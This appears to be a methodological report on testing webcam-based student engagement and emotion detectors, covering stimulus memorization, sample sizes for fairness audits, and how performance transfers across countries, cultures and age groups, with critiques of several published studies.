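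In datasets labelled by the emotion that each video is meant to evoke, a model that identifies the video can get the label right without detecting any emotion. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published methods on two such EEG datasets, FACED (123 people, 28 clips) and SEED (15 people, 15 clips). Each method uses an encoder to summarize the brain waves and a classifier to predict the emotion from that summary. A simple program given only the summaries could identify the clip 6 to 15 times as often as by guessing.

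Xu and Plataniotis then held out a block of people and a block of videos and retrained each classifier on the rest. Comparing the result with the published accuracy would have been unfair, because the classifier now had fewer videos to learn from. They compared it with the same classifier's accuracy on the same unseen people watching videos from the training set, so only the familiarity of the videos differed. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled training labels, to measure any difference that the procedure itself creates. These are the results for DAEST, one of the three methods, when it had to distinguish positive from negative emotions on FACED:

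| Training labels | Seen videos | Unseen videos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 81.76% | 61.01% | 20.75 |
| Shuffled | 54.73% | 60.10% | −5.37 |
| Corrected loss | | | 20.75 − (−5.37) = 26.12 |

Shuffled labels contain no information, so accuracy should be 50%. It was higher because all three methods use the checkpoint that scores best on the test data. Some checkpoints score well by chance, and this raises accuracy more when the test set is small, as it was for the unseen videos.

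The corrected losses ranged from 2.17 to 44.43 points across the eight combinations of method and dataset that Xu and Plataniotis report. On unseen videos, DAEST scored less than one point higher with true labels than with shuffled ones, and CLISA scored slightly lower with true labels than with shuffled ones. MSHCL scored 74.02% with true labels and 58.37% with shuffled ones, so it seems to have learned something about emotion that carries over to new videos.

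Xu and Plataniotis consider their figures a lower bound, because the encoders had already trained on every video and only the classifiers were tested on new ones. Part of the 44-point loss could also reflect too little variety in training. That loss was measured on the nine-emotion version of FACED, in which most emotions have only three clips, so holding some out leaves the classifier few training examples of the emotions it is tested on.

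The effect of shared material isn't always large. In *CoupleFlow*, sharing stories between the training and test sets added at most 2.0 points. An engagement dataset whose annotators judge each clip separately should be less affected than one whose labels come from the video. But the university can't measure the effect with a single lecture, so it should record several and hold out at least one, along with the test students.

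### How many students a comparison needs

Suppose the detector's true recall is 0.80 for women and 0.70 for men. A test with 80% power would detect this difference four times out of five. If the university also accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, the number of independent cases it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

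The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The products 0.80 × 0.20 and 0.70 × 0.30 measure how much individual results vary in each group.

Only clips in which the student really is disengaged count as cases, because recall is calculated from those clips alone. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the same point about medical models, where the number of sick patients in the smaller group limits what an audit can detect. If 20% of clips show disengagement and each student supplies one clip, the university needs 290 / 0.20 = 1,450 students per group to get 290 cases in each.

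Using many clips per student reduces that number, but much less than the clip count suggests. If a detector misses one of a student's disengaged clips, perhaps because of the student's glasses or a habitually blank expression, it will probably miss others too. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of relevant clips per student and ρ is the correlation between results on two clips of the same student. With 100 relevant clips and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Each student's 100 clips are worth 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3 independent cases, so the university needs 290 / 3.26 ≈ 89 students per group, or about 90. At 20% disengagement, 100 relevant clips means filming each student for about 83 minutes.

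| Relevant clips per student | Students per group, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 56 | 108 | 160 |
| 100 | 32 | 90 | 147 |
| No limit | 29 | 87 | 145 |

Filming each student for longer soon helps little. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten relevant clips per student to 100 reduces the number of students needed per group by only 18, and no amount of filming brings that number below 87. Recruiting more students is usually a better use of the money.

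The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.3, as the table shows, so the university should estimate the correlation from a pilot study. The calculation also assumes groups of equal size, the same number of relevant clips for every student, and one comparison chosen in advance. Detecting a smaller gap requires a much larger sample. Distinguishing recall of 0.80 from 0.75 takes about 1,090 independent cases per group, or roughly 335 students.

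With five women and five men in its test set, the university could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as recall of 0.80 for one group and 0.37 for the other. The formula behind this estimate is unreliable for so few people. If the university recruits 20 women and 20 men and tests everyone once through cross-validation, the detectable gap shrinks to about 0.22.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that a group of a few people may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, even if its results look very different from everyone else's. For example, if a detector flags half of all students but none of the three who wear headscarves, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

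Statistical significance is therefore a poor way to rank problems by size. Roy and colleagues compared patient groups in synthetic data by 15 attributes, such as income and insurance. The number of significant results for each attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap between groups, and 0.78 with that gap divided by the smallest gap the test could detect. A test can miss a harmful gap in a small group yet find a minor one in a large group significant.

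### A fairness experiment with nine test students

Fragkiadakis and colleagues tried to even out a model's errors on DIPSER, the classroom dataset from Alicante. They split its 57 students into 39 for training, nine for validation and nine for testing. The test set had six women and three men, according to software estimates, and one person in the oldest age group. It contained 15,636 ten-second windows, but if errors within a person correlate at 0.3, the three men's windows provide only about as much information as ten independent ones.

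Fragkiadakis and colleagues trained each model ten times, from different random starting points, or seeds, to predict attention on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, which combined face video with smartwatch data, had a mean absolute error of 0.283. That is only 9% lower than the 0.312 error from always predicting the training set's average attention. This constant guess is hard to beat because most of the labels lie between 2 and 3. A model using only the smartwatch data did no better than the guess, with an error of 0.313.

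The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective of the best model:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (highest group error − lowest group error).

The number λ sets how much the gap counts. They tried several values, ruled out any that raised the validation error by more than 0.02, and preferred those that most reliably reduced the gap on the validation students. This gave 0.7 for gender and 0.8 for age.

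| | Validation, no penalty | Validation, with penalty | Test, no penalty | Test, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender penalty** | | | | |
| Gap | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Worst-group error | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.296 |
| Overall error | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| **Age penalty** | | | | |
| Gap | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| Worst-group error | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.348 |
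| Overall error | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.292 |

The gender penalty removed three-quarters of the gap on the validation students, but on the test students the gap grew by almost half. It shrank there in only four of the ten runs. The age penalty also helped on the validation students but made every measure worse on the test students.

The researchers chose both λ and the checkpoint using results from the nine people in the validation set, so some of the apparent success on that set came from this selection. Fragkiadakis and colleagues blame the small number of students in each group, which lets one person's behaviour change the result. The oldest group had only one student and the lowest error of any age group, so the test gap of 0.126 depends directly on that student.

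To check whether the original split of the students was unlucky, they repeated the experiment with ten new splits. The age penalty reduced the validation gap in nine of them, by 0.029 on average, but reduced the test gap in only two, and the average test gap rose by 0.007. The gender penalty reduced the validation gap in six and the test gap in three, and the average test gap rose by 0.012. Overall test error fell slightly, by 0.006 with the age penalty and 0.003 with the gender penalty, although it had risen in the original split.

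These results give no reason to use the penalty on DIPSER, but they don't show that it makes models less fair. In the original division, the gender gap rose by 0.007 on a five-point scale, while its standard deviation between runs was about 0.015. That standard deviation reflects only the random starting points. All ten runs used the same three men, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change with three other men.

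### What to report

The university should state how many people from each group were in the training, validation and test sets, and how many relevant clips each person supplied. It should also describe the split in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including whether the test lectures appeared in training, which data it used to choose the checkpoint, and whether it made altered copies of clips before splitting. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* found that the way researchers split EEG data on mental workload could change accuracy by up to 12.7 points for one type of classifier and 30.4 for another.

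Every error rate and gap needs an interval calculated by resampling people. If a test included 20 women and 20 men, a computer draws 20 of each at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap from all the clips of everyone drawn. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suo and colleagues used this method with 20,000 rounds, after averaging each participant's repeated sessions. Resampling clips instead would make the interval far too narrow. If 20 women have 100 relevant clips each, recall is 0.80 and the within-student correlation is 0.3, treating clips as independent gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.82. Resampling women gives roughly 0.70 to 0.90.

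Resampling can't make up for having very few people in a group. Drawing three times with replacement from three men gives only ten different combinations, all made up of those same men. With so few people, it is better to make no claim about the group and publish each person's error instead, provided nobody can be identified from the figures.

The gap also needs to be compared with chance, because it can never be negative and will rarely be exactly zero. The university can shuffle the gender labels among the test students many times and see how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Comparing more groups produces larger gaps by chance, which may partly explain why DIPSER's age gap, across four groups, was larger than its gender gap.

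The university should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, on several divisions of the students and publish the result for each one. Averaging ten such results doesn't justify a narrower interval, because they all come from the same 40 students. If recall is 0.78 for women and 0.75 for men, with 20 students and 2,000 relevant clips in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +18 points. The university should then report that it could not rule out a gap of 18 points, rather than that it found no bias.

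## Testing across countries and cultures

Even a careful test on the university's own students can't show how well the webcam detector will work at the partner university abroad. Finding that out requires a transfer test, which means testing a model on people, places or conditions absent from its training data.

### Test designs

Researchers with recordings from several countries can divide them in different ways.

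| Design | Training data | Test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home test | Country A | Other people in A | Performance for new people at home |
| Train in one country, test in another | Country A | Country B | What happens if B adopts A's model |
| Leave one country out | Every country except B | Country B | Performance in a new country after more varied training |
| Pool all | Every country | Other people in the same countries | How well one shared model serves the countries that supplied data |

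Pooling data from several countries doesn't test whether a model will work in a new one, because every country in the test set also supplied training data. The model could do well in all of them and still fail in a country it wasn't trained on.

A drop in the score abroad is also hard to interpret without a home test in each country. Suppose the university and its partner each train a detector on the same number of students, and test both detectors on students who were in neither training set. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

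| | Tested on home students | Tested on partner students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on home students | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Trained on partner students | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The home detector scores 0.14 lower at the partner university than at home. Training on local data would recover only 0.04 of that, because a detector trained on the partner's own students reaches just 0.70 there. The other 0.10 must have a cause other than cultural difference, such as worse webcams or less reliable labels there.

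### Mood and phones in eight countries

For *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) ran the same study at one university in each of eight countries: China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. In the autumn of 2020, 678 students installed an Android app that recorded data from their phone's sensors and prompted them about 20 times a day to rate how they felt, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers summarised the phone data from the ten minutes around each of 329,974 reports as 105 features, such as steps taken, Wi-Fi signal strength and time spent in each type of app, and trained models to infer the student's mood from them. The simpler version of the task was to separate negative moods from all others.

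They tested every model in two ways. The first kept the test students out of the training data. The second included half of each test student's reports in the training data and tested the model on the other half, which made the model partly personalised.

| Training data besides the test students' own | AUROC, unseen students | AUROC, partly personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.41 to 0.62 (average 0.51) | 0.78 to 0.98 (average 0.85) |
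| One other country | 0.46 to 0.52 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| The seven other countries | 0.41 to 0.56 | Not reported |
| All eight countries | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The scores for one other country are averages over the seven countries where each model was foreign. (The study gives 0.55 as the top of the range for unseen students, but that is the figure for China, whose seven published scores average 0.50.)

Meegahapola and colleagues conclude that mood models generalise poorly to new countries, even after partial personalisation. The personalised scores support this, since they fall from an average of 0.85 at home to about 0.69 abroad. The scores for unseen students are nearly equal at home and abroad, but they were already close to chance at home and had little room to fall. They therefore can't show whether the models generalise to new countries.

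This matters because a new user normally has no labelled data. If the partner university adopts the webcam detector, nobody will have labelled half of each student's clips beforehand, so the relevant scores are those for unseen students. These scores might be better in another year, since most of the students were studying from home because of the pandemic, and Meegahapola and colleagues suspect that this made location and movement less informative.

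The personalised scores also overstate how well the models predict mood. Students reported their mood every 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers appear to have divided each student's reports at random, so a model often had to predict a mood at three o'clock after training on the same student's moods at two and four. As with other random splits, the model could also rely on recognising the student. In China, the feature most strongly associated with positive mood was altitude, which may reflect where a student lives more than how the student feels.

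Still, the training data from other students must have mattered, because the personalised models did worse when those data came from abroad. The amount of foreign data, which could have outweighed the test students' own reports, doesn't seem to explain the drop, since models trained on Italy's 151,342 reports averaged 0.69 abroad, the same as models trained on Denmark's 10,010.

Training on seven countries instead of one gave no clear benefit for unseen students in the eighth. When each of the eight countries was excluded from training in turn, the average score was 0.51, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.55 if each country counts as one observation. Some countries' results are very unstable. Mexico had only 20 participants, so each test there used about four people, and the score for training and testing within Mexico was 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across ten repetitions.

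Personalised models transferred better between European countries. The Italian model scored 0.78 in the UK and 0.76 in Denmark, but no more than 0.70 elsewhere. A model trained on all three European countries scored 0.89, while one trained on China, India and Mongolia scored 0.79. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that European students have similar daily routines. However, Italy supplied 80% of the European reports. With equal numbers from each country, the European model scored 0.86, almost the same as the 0.85 average for the three countries' separate models.

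### Conversations in nine languages

MultiMediate is a yearly competition in which teams predict, for every video frame, how engaged a speaker is on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers keep the test labels secret and score the predictions by concordance correlation. The competition used a single collection of recordings until *MULTIMEDIATE '24* (Müller, Dietz and colleagues, 2024) added two more test sets. *MultiMediate '25* (Withanage Don, Funk and colleagues, 2025) added recordings from Japan. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which also includes children's play sessions.

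| Adult test set | Setting | Test sessions | Best 2024 | Best 2025 | Best 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoXi | An expert and a novice talk through screens; sites in France, Germany and the UK | 6 English, 6 French, 4 German | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| NoXi, added languages | The same | 4 Indonesian, 4 Spanish, 2 Arabic, 2 Italian | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MPIIGroupInteraction | Three or four people sit together and discuss a controversial topic | 6 German | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
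| NoXi-J | Nearly the same as NoXi; site in Japan | 6 Japanese, 4 Chinese | – | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Each score is the best any team reached on that test set, so the scores in a column can belong to different teams. Funk and colleagues (2026) think progress is levelling off, citing a gain of only 0.03 on NoXi since 2025. The two hardest test sets improved by 0.08 each, so the plateau applies mainly to the original recordings. The best average over all four sets on MultiMediate's *Engagement Estimation Leaderboard* rose from 0.70 to 0.74.

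Most of these scores don't measure how well a model transfers to a population it wasn't trained on. Teams had labelled training sessions in Japanese and Chinese, and they could adapt their models to six labelled group discussions, as the team that scored 0.75 on the German discussions did. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* describes the winning system of 2025. It learns a separate set of numbers for each collection and receives the matching set with every recording, so it would have no set for recordings from a new country. On validation data, using these sets raised its score from 0.669 to 0.705 on NoXi-J and from 0.822 to 0.837 on NoXi.

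The added languages are the exception, because teams had no labelled sessions in them. A score of 0.80 on these languages is good evidence that a model can handle a new language, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new country, since all of these conversations took place at the three European sites. Some NoXi participants took part in sessions in more than one language, so the test may include people who also appear in the training data.

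### Separating culture from recording conditions

The organisers' own simple models are more useful than the winning entries for finding out what causes a loss. For the 2026 edition, Funk and colleagues trained a small neural network on NoXi for each type of feature, without any data from the added languages or the group discussions. These are some of the results:

| Features | NoXi | Added languages | German group discussions |
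|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Swin Transformer (video) | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| OpenPose (body position) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| eGeMAPS (voice) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| w2v-BERT (voice) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (words) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

With VideoMAE, performance fell by 0.05 on new languages in the same kind of recording. It fell by 0.59 on group discussions in German, even though German was one of the training languages. If the discussions had been in Korean, researchers could easily have blamed the larger drop on culture.

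We can't tell from this comparison which part of the new setting made the results worse. The speakers sat instead of standing, faced each other instead of a screen, and had no expert and novice roles. The cameras and the number of people also changed. Finding out would require changing one condition at a time, for example by recording pairs of people in the room where the groups met.

eGeMAPS, a set of 88 voice features such as pitch and loudness, still scored 0.45 on the group discussions. People had marked by hand who was speaking when, so the features came from the right person's voice. This can't fully explain the score, because w2v-BERT used the same separated voices and fell to 0.05. A university that wanted to use a voice model in seminars would also have to separate the speakers, probably with software that makes mistakes.

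The exact size of these losses is uncertain. VideoMAE scored 0.21 on the same group discussions in 2025, and eGeMAPS scored only 0.15 in 2024. MultiMediate's organisers announced in *Updated Datasets for Cross-cultural Multi-domain Engagement Estimation* (2025) that the features for the NoXi recordings had been out of sync with the videos and that the language information was sometimes wrong. They corrected both, so results from before May 2025 aren't fully comparable with later ones.

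A small loss on a new language may also have causes other than culture. Müller and colleagues found that the body-position score fell from 0.48 on NoXi to 0.41 on the added languages. They attribute losses of this kind to different norms of nonverbal behaviour. But the added languages had only 12 sessions, so differences between individuals could produce the same drop. The best system that year scored 0.73 on the added languages and 0.72 on NoXi.

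### The recordings from Japan

The organisers' 2026 scores on NoXi-J are also low, at 0.31 for eGeMAPS and 0.22 for VideoMAE. The organisers trained a separate model on NoXi-J for this test, so these scores don't measure how well a model transfers from Europe to Asia.

The real transfer results come from 2025, when Withanage Don and colleagues trained models on each collection and tested them on both:

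| Features | Trained on NoXi, tested on NoXi | Trained on NoXi, tested on NoXi-J | Trained on NoXi-J, tested on NoXi-J | Trained on NoXi-J, tested on NoXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS (voice) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| CLIP (images) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

(The paper's table of competition results swaps the baseline's scores on NoXi-J and the group discussions, so it shows 0.44 for NoXi-J instead of 0.13.)

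The European eGeMAPS model scored 0.44 lower on the recordings from Japan (NoXi-J) than on the European ones. A model trained on NoXi-J scored only 0.17 higher on those recordings than the European model did, so most of the loss would have remained even with local training data. For VideoMAE, local training data added just 0.04, and the model trained in Japan scored higher on the European recordings than on the Japanese ones. Engagement seems harder for these simple models to predict in NoXi-J. Withanage Don and colleagues say that NoXi-J differs from NoXi in language, culture, recording and annotation, and these scores can't show which of those is responsible.

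There are also signs of real differences in behaviour. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (Funk, Okada and André, 2024) reports correlations between novices' behaviour and their rated engagement. Smiling had a correlation of 0.27 with engagement in the Japanese sessions and 0.11 to 0.14 in the European ones. Overall body movement had a correlation of 0.04 in Japan and 0.15 to 0.22 in Europe. Within Europe, energetic hand movements went with lower engagement in the German sessions (−0.13) and higher engagement in the French ones (0.12), so a model that learned this pattern from the German sessions would make slightly worse predictions for the French ones. All of these correlations are weak, and they depend on the annotators as well as the speakers.

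The same study trained a model on each language and tested it on four sessions of every other language. The Japanese model had a mean squared error of 0.017 on Japanese sessions and 0.044 to 0.046 on European ones. Ratings were generally noticeably higher in the Japanese sessions, which may explain part of the gap. A model that follows every rise and fall in engagement but always predicts 0.15 too high still has a mean squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225.

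Among the models trained on a single European language, the English one did best on the Japanese sessions, with an error of 0.026. Funk and colleagues (2024) think this is probably because its speakers came from more than ten cultural backgrounds. But the French model, whose speakers came from only four, did almost as well, with an error of 0.027, so the comparison is very little evidence that diversity helped.

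Withanage Don and colleagues also checked whether models rated speakers of some languages too low. Among people with the same true engagement, the European VideoMAE model rated Japanese and Chinese speakers 0.11 to 0.12 lower than speakers in general. The eGeMAPS model showed almost no difference, and they describe voice features as accurate and comparatively fair. On NoXi-J, however, this model scored only 0.13, so the small gap is weak evidence of fairness there.

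### Speech and brain signals

In newer speech studies, too, it is often hard to separate the effect of language from the effects of everything that changed with it. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, a 2026 study, trained models on English and tested them on Mandarin, and the reverse. One model trained on English labelled all five depressed Mandarin speakers in the test as depressed, but also at least four of the five healthy ones. The English recordings contain spontaneous speech and the Mandarin ones structured speech, which may, according to the study, explain why transfer worked differently in the two directions.

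*Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026) tested whether software can tell which words a speaker stresses, a simpler task than recognising emotion. Models transferred well between related languages, such as French and Spanish, and much worse between European languages and Chinese. The distance between languages doesn't fully explain the poor transfer, because Chinese was also the hardest language for models trained on it, partly because annotators agreed less about which words were stressed. A model trained on all the languages often matched or beat the single-language models, but it also had more training data than any of them.

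A dataset with many hours of speech can still have too few speakers. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) sets up nine tests in which a model trained on one language must recognise emotions in another. One of its datasets has about 29 hours of recordings, but from only ten English and ten Mandarin speakers. When a model is trained on one of these languages and tested on the other, the effect of a few unusual voices could be mistaken for a difference between the languages.

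Pooling data from several countries can make a model seem more widely tested than it is. For *EEG Emotion Recognition Through Deep Learning*, Dolgopolyi and Chatzipanagiotou (2025) combined brain-wave recordings from China, France and Germany and reached 91% accuracy on three emotions. They split the 1,455 recordings at random and kept the same people in the training and test sets, to imitate a system that each user calibrates. The 91% therefore doesn't show how well the model would work on new people, whether from these three countries or elsewhere. The same data could be used to test transfer between countries, for example by training on the Chinese and German participants and testing on the French ones.

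### Head coverings

Some differences between countries affect what a camera can record. In *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring*, Mehdizadeh and Barakati (2026) tested a video system in classrooms in Kuwait and the United States. It was about 87% accurate on held-out data and agreed with surveys of the class about 82% of the time. They report that head coverings and differences in expressive behaviour "modestly influenced" how sensitive the system was to signs of engagement.

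An overall accuracy of 87% could hide a large gap. If 10% of the images show students with head coverings, and the system is right on 69% of those and 89% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 69% + 0.9 × 89% = 87%. Comparing Kuwait with the United States wouldn't measure this gap either, because both countries have students with and without head coverings. The university should record whether each student's face or head is partly covered, and compare error rates between the two groups within each country.

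### Country as a stand-in for culture

Meegahapola and colleagues use country and culture interchangeably for practical reasons, but acknowledge that one country can contain many cultures. They note that their London university has many more international students than their Indian one. The countries also differed in ways that have little to do with culture. Danish participants were 30 years old on average, and Mongolian participants were 22. Seven of the universities were teaching remotely, while the Chinese one was under no strict lockdown.

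Language is also a poor label for culture in NoXi. The Chinese speakers in NoXi-J were living in Japan, and the researchers recruited them because many were available near the recording site. Many of the Japanese participants came through an employment agency, while the European participants came from research institutes and their social circles.

How researchers recruit people can create what looks like a cultural trait. *TEIDAN* (2026), a collection of group conversations in English and Japanese, found that Japanese speakers took shorter turns and that their listeners joined in before they had finished. It relates this to accounts of Japanese culture as attentive to other people. But the Japanese participants were colleagues from one laboratory, while the English speakers were strangers, and English-speaking colleagues might well join in early too.

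Models can also fail when tested on a different population in the same country. Meegahapola and colleagues describe an American study that predicted depression from phone location data. The method reached an AUROC of 0.82 among students, but only 0.57 in a sample from across the United States.

With one university per country, no statistical method can separate the effect of the country from the effect of the university. The webcam team should therefore add a second university at home before it interprets a drop in performance abroad. If the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 at the second home university and to 0.70 at the partner university abroad, changing universities probably explains most of the loss. The team should also ask students where they grew up, which languages they speak and how long they have lived in the country, so that it can compare, for example, Chinese students in Japan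 with students in China and with Japanese students in Japan.

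## Testing across age groups

The university's 40 recruits are all under 26, but 15 per cent of its online students are over 40, so it can test a different group without a partner abroad. It may also later want to offer its lectures to schools or to retired people. The effect of age is about as hard to isolate as the effect of country, because children, students and pensioners usually do different things in front of a camera. A drop in accuracy can come from differences in the task as easily as from differences in the face.

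### What changes with age

*Deep Adaptation of Adult-Child Facial Expressions by Fusing Landmark Features* (2022) notes that the shape and movement of the face develop gradually throughout childhood. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) measured changes later in life using FACES, a collection of 2,052 studio photographs from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The photographs show 58 people aged 19 to 31, 56 aged 39 to 55 and 57 aged 69 to 80, each posing a neutral face and five emotions. Software marked 68 points on each face, and Wang compared how the points moved from a person's neutral photograph to each expression. On a scale where 1 means the points moved in exactly the same directions, the average young and older expressions had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.99 for anger, disgust, fear and happiness, but only 0.63 for sadness. Older people were also slightly less consistent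 when they posed the same expression twice.

Other effects are plausible but less well supported. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga suggest that children's faces and speech may be less distinct than adults', and that children's expressions may not match their feelings. Children have higher voices, so a model trained on adults might mistake a child's normal pitch for excitement. Alzheimer's disease can impair facial expression, which would affect a few of the oldest users much more than the rest.

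Engagement also looks different at different ages. A nine-year-old who turns to a classmate may be doing what the teacher asked. *ChildGaze* (2026) points out that labels for individual actions, such as reading or raising a hand, don't show whether a child is taking part in something with another person. Questionnaires have to change too. Cognia's *Technical Brief Student Engagement Survey* (2022) describes a 21-item survey with separate wording for grades 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 12. *Annotating Student Engagement Across Grades 1-12* (Alyuz, Aslan and colleagues, 2021) examines how engagement labels relate to students' demographics and expressiveness. Expressiveness matters because an observer could easily mistake a child with a blank face for a bored one.

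### Older faces

Wang ran five published expression models on the FACES photographs without retraining them. All of them had learned expressions from internet photographs, in either AffectNet or RAF-DB. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Training data | Aged 19–31 | Aged 39–55 | Aged 69–80 | Gap, youngest to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
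| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 11.7 |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 | 14.7 |

Online students in their forties and early fifties fall in the middle group, where the models already lost 6 to 9 points. In the earlier *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues used the same photographs to test commercial systems from Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies in 2019 and 2020. All four systems also did best on young adults and worst on older ones, and none exceeded 68% accuracy on the older group.

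The photographs of older people are also harder for humans. Raters chose the intended expression for 85% of the young faces and 76% of the older ones. Wang nevertheless concludes that most of the gap comes from the models. The overall figures don't establish this. On a version of the score that suits comparison with people, the human loss of 8.6 points is about three-quarters of the AffectNet models' loss and half of the RAF-DB models'. Better evidence comes from the losses on each expression, in percentage points:

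| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60.7 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | 37.3 | 1.9 |
| Disgust | 1.3 | 30.5 | 13.1 |
| Anger | −2.2 (a gain) | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Sadness | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Average | 11.7 | 16.3 | 8.6 |

Neutral faces account for 86% of the AffectNet models' loss. These models recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but only about 30% of older ones, and labelled most of the rest sad or angry. That would be a serious fault in an engagement detector, because people listening to a lecture often have a neutral face.

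In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) trained three other networks on AffectNet and found the same confusion. Average F1 was 0.83 to 0.84 for adults under 60, 0.74 to 0.78 for children and 0.73 to 0.75 for people over 60. With children, the networks often made the opposite mistake, labelling sad and angry faces neutral.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and folds make a resting face look sad or angry. Wang rejects this explanation because a classifier that used only the positions of facial points, with no information about skin, also lost 8.3 points on older faces. But that classifier only had to tell the five emotions apart, with each person's neutral face as the starting point, so its result doesn't explain errors on neutral faces, where wrinkles remain a plausible cause.

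Wang also ran a transfer test with the same camera and lighting throughout. The five networks turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the expression from those numbers, using either 36 young or 36 older people. With the RAF-DB version of POSTER++, the classifier trained on young people scored 94.7% on other young people and 73.7% on older people. Training on older people raised the score for older people to 87.4%, recovering 13.7 of the 21 points lost. Across the five networks, older training data recovered 45% to 65% of the loss. The gap between age groups shrank by more than that, to about 4 points or less, but partly because the classifiers trained on older people did worse on young people.

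Wang, Kim and colleagues, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues all tested their models on posed studio photographs of the same 57 older people. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence about those photographs than about older people in general. The collection also has nobody between 56 and 68. Outside the studio, *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) found large differences between individuals, which an average for "older adults" would hide.

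### Children's faces

*A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems* (Bryant and Howard, 2019) tested eight commercial systems in 2018 on five collections of children's photographs. Sighthound recognised 62% of the children's expressions, compared with 76% of adults' expressions in a separate study. Microsoft's system recognised 59% of the children's and 61% of the adults'. Human raters averaged more than 80% for every emotion, but the comparison favours them because Bryant and Howard kept only photographs on which most raters had agreed with the label.

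Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five newer models, all trained on AffectNet. Accuracy was 66% to 96% on 80 posed studio photographs, but only 49% to 64% on CAFE, a more varied collection of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight. The models averaged 59% on CAFE and 58% on AffectNet's own validation photographs, which show mostly adults, so the lower accuracy on CAFE isn't enough to conclude that they fail on young children. The two collections differ in many ways, and Hallmen and colleagues say that their study design doesn't isolate the effect of age.

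Two of their other results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar recordings rather than from the children's age. One model, EmoNet, also predicts how pleasant a person's feelings are. Its concordance correlation was 0.68 on AffectNet, 0.22 on videos of children and 0.21 on a new set of videos of adults, so it did about as poorly on unfamiliar videos of adults as on those of children. In the other experiment, the researchers retrained the last layer of each model on three of the four collections of children's photographs and tested the model on the fourth. Accuracy rose by at most 5 points, and fell for two of the models. If the main difficulty were children's faces in general, training on other children's photographs should have helped more.

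The models did make some consistent mistakes. On average, they labelled 56% of CAFE's fearful faces as surprised and only 38% as fearful. They were right on 69% of faces with closed mouths and 46% with open mouths. When they got an open-mouthed face wrong, they usually labelled it as surprised. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the different mix of emotions in the two groups, and correcting for this leaves a gap of 10 to 21 points. CAFE contains no adults, so these results don't show whether the models mislabel open-mouthed adults too.

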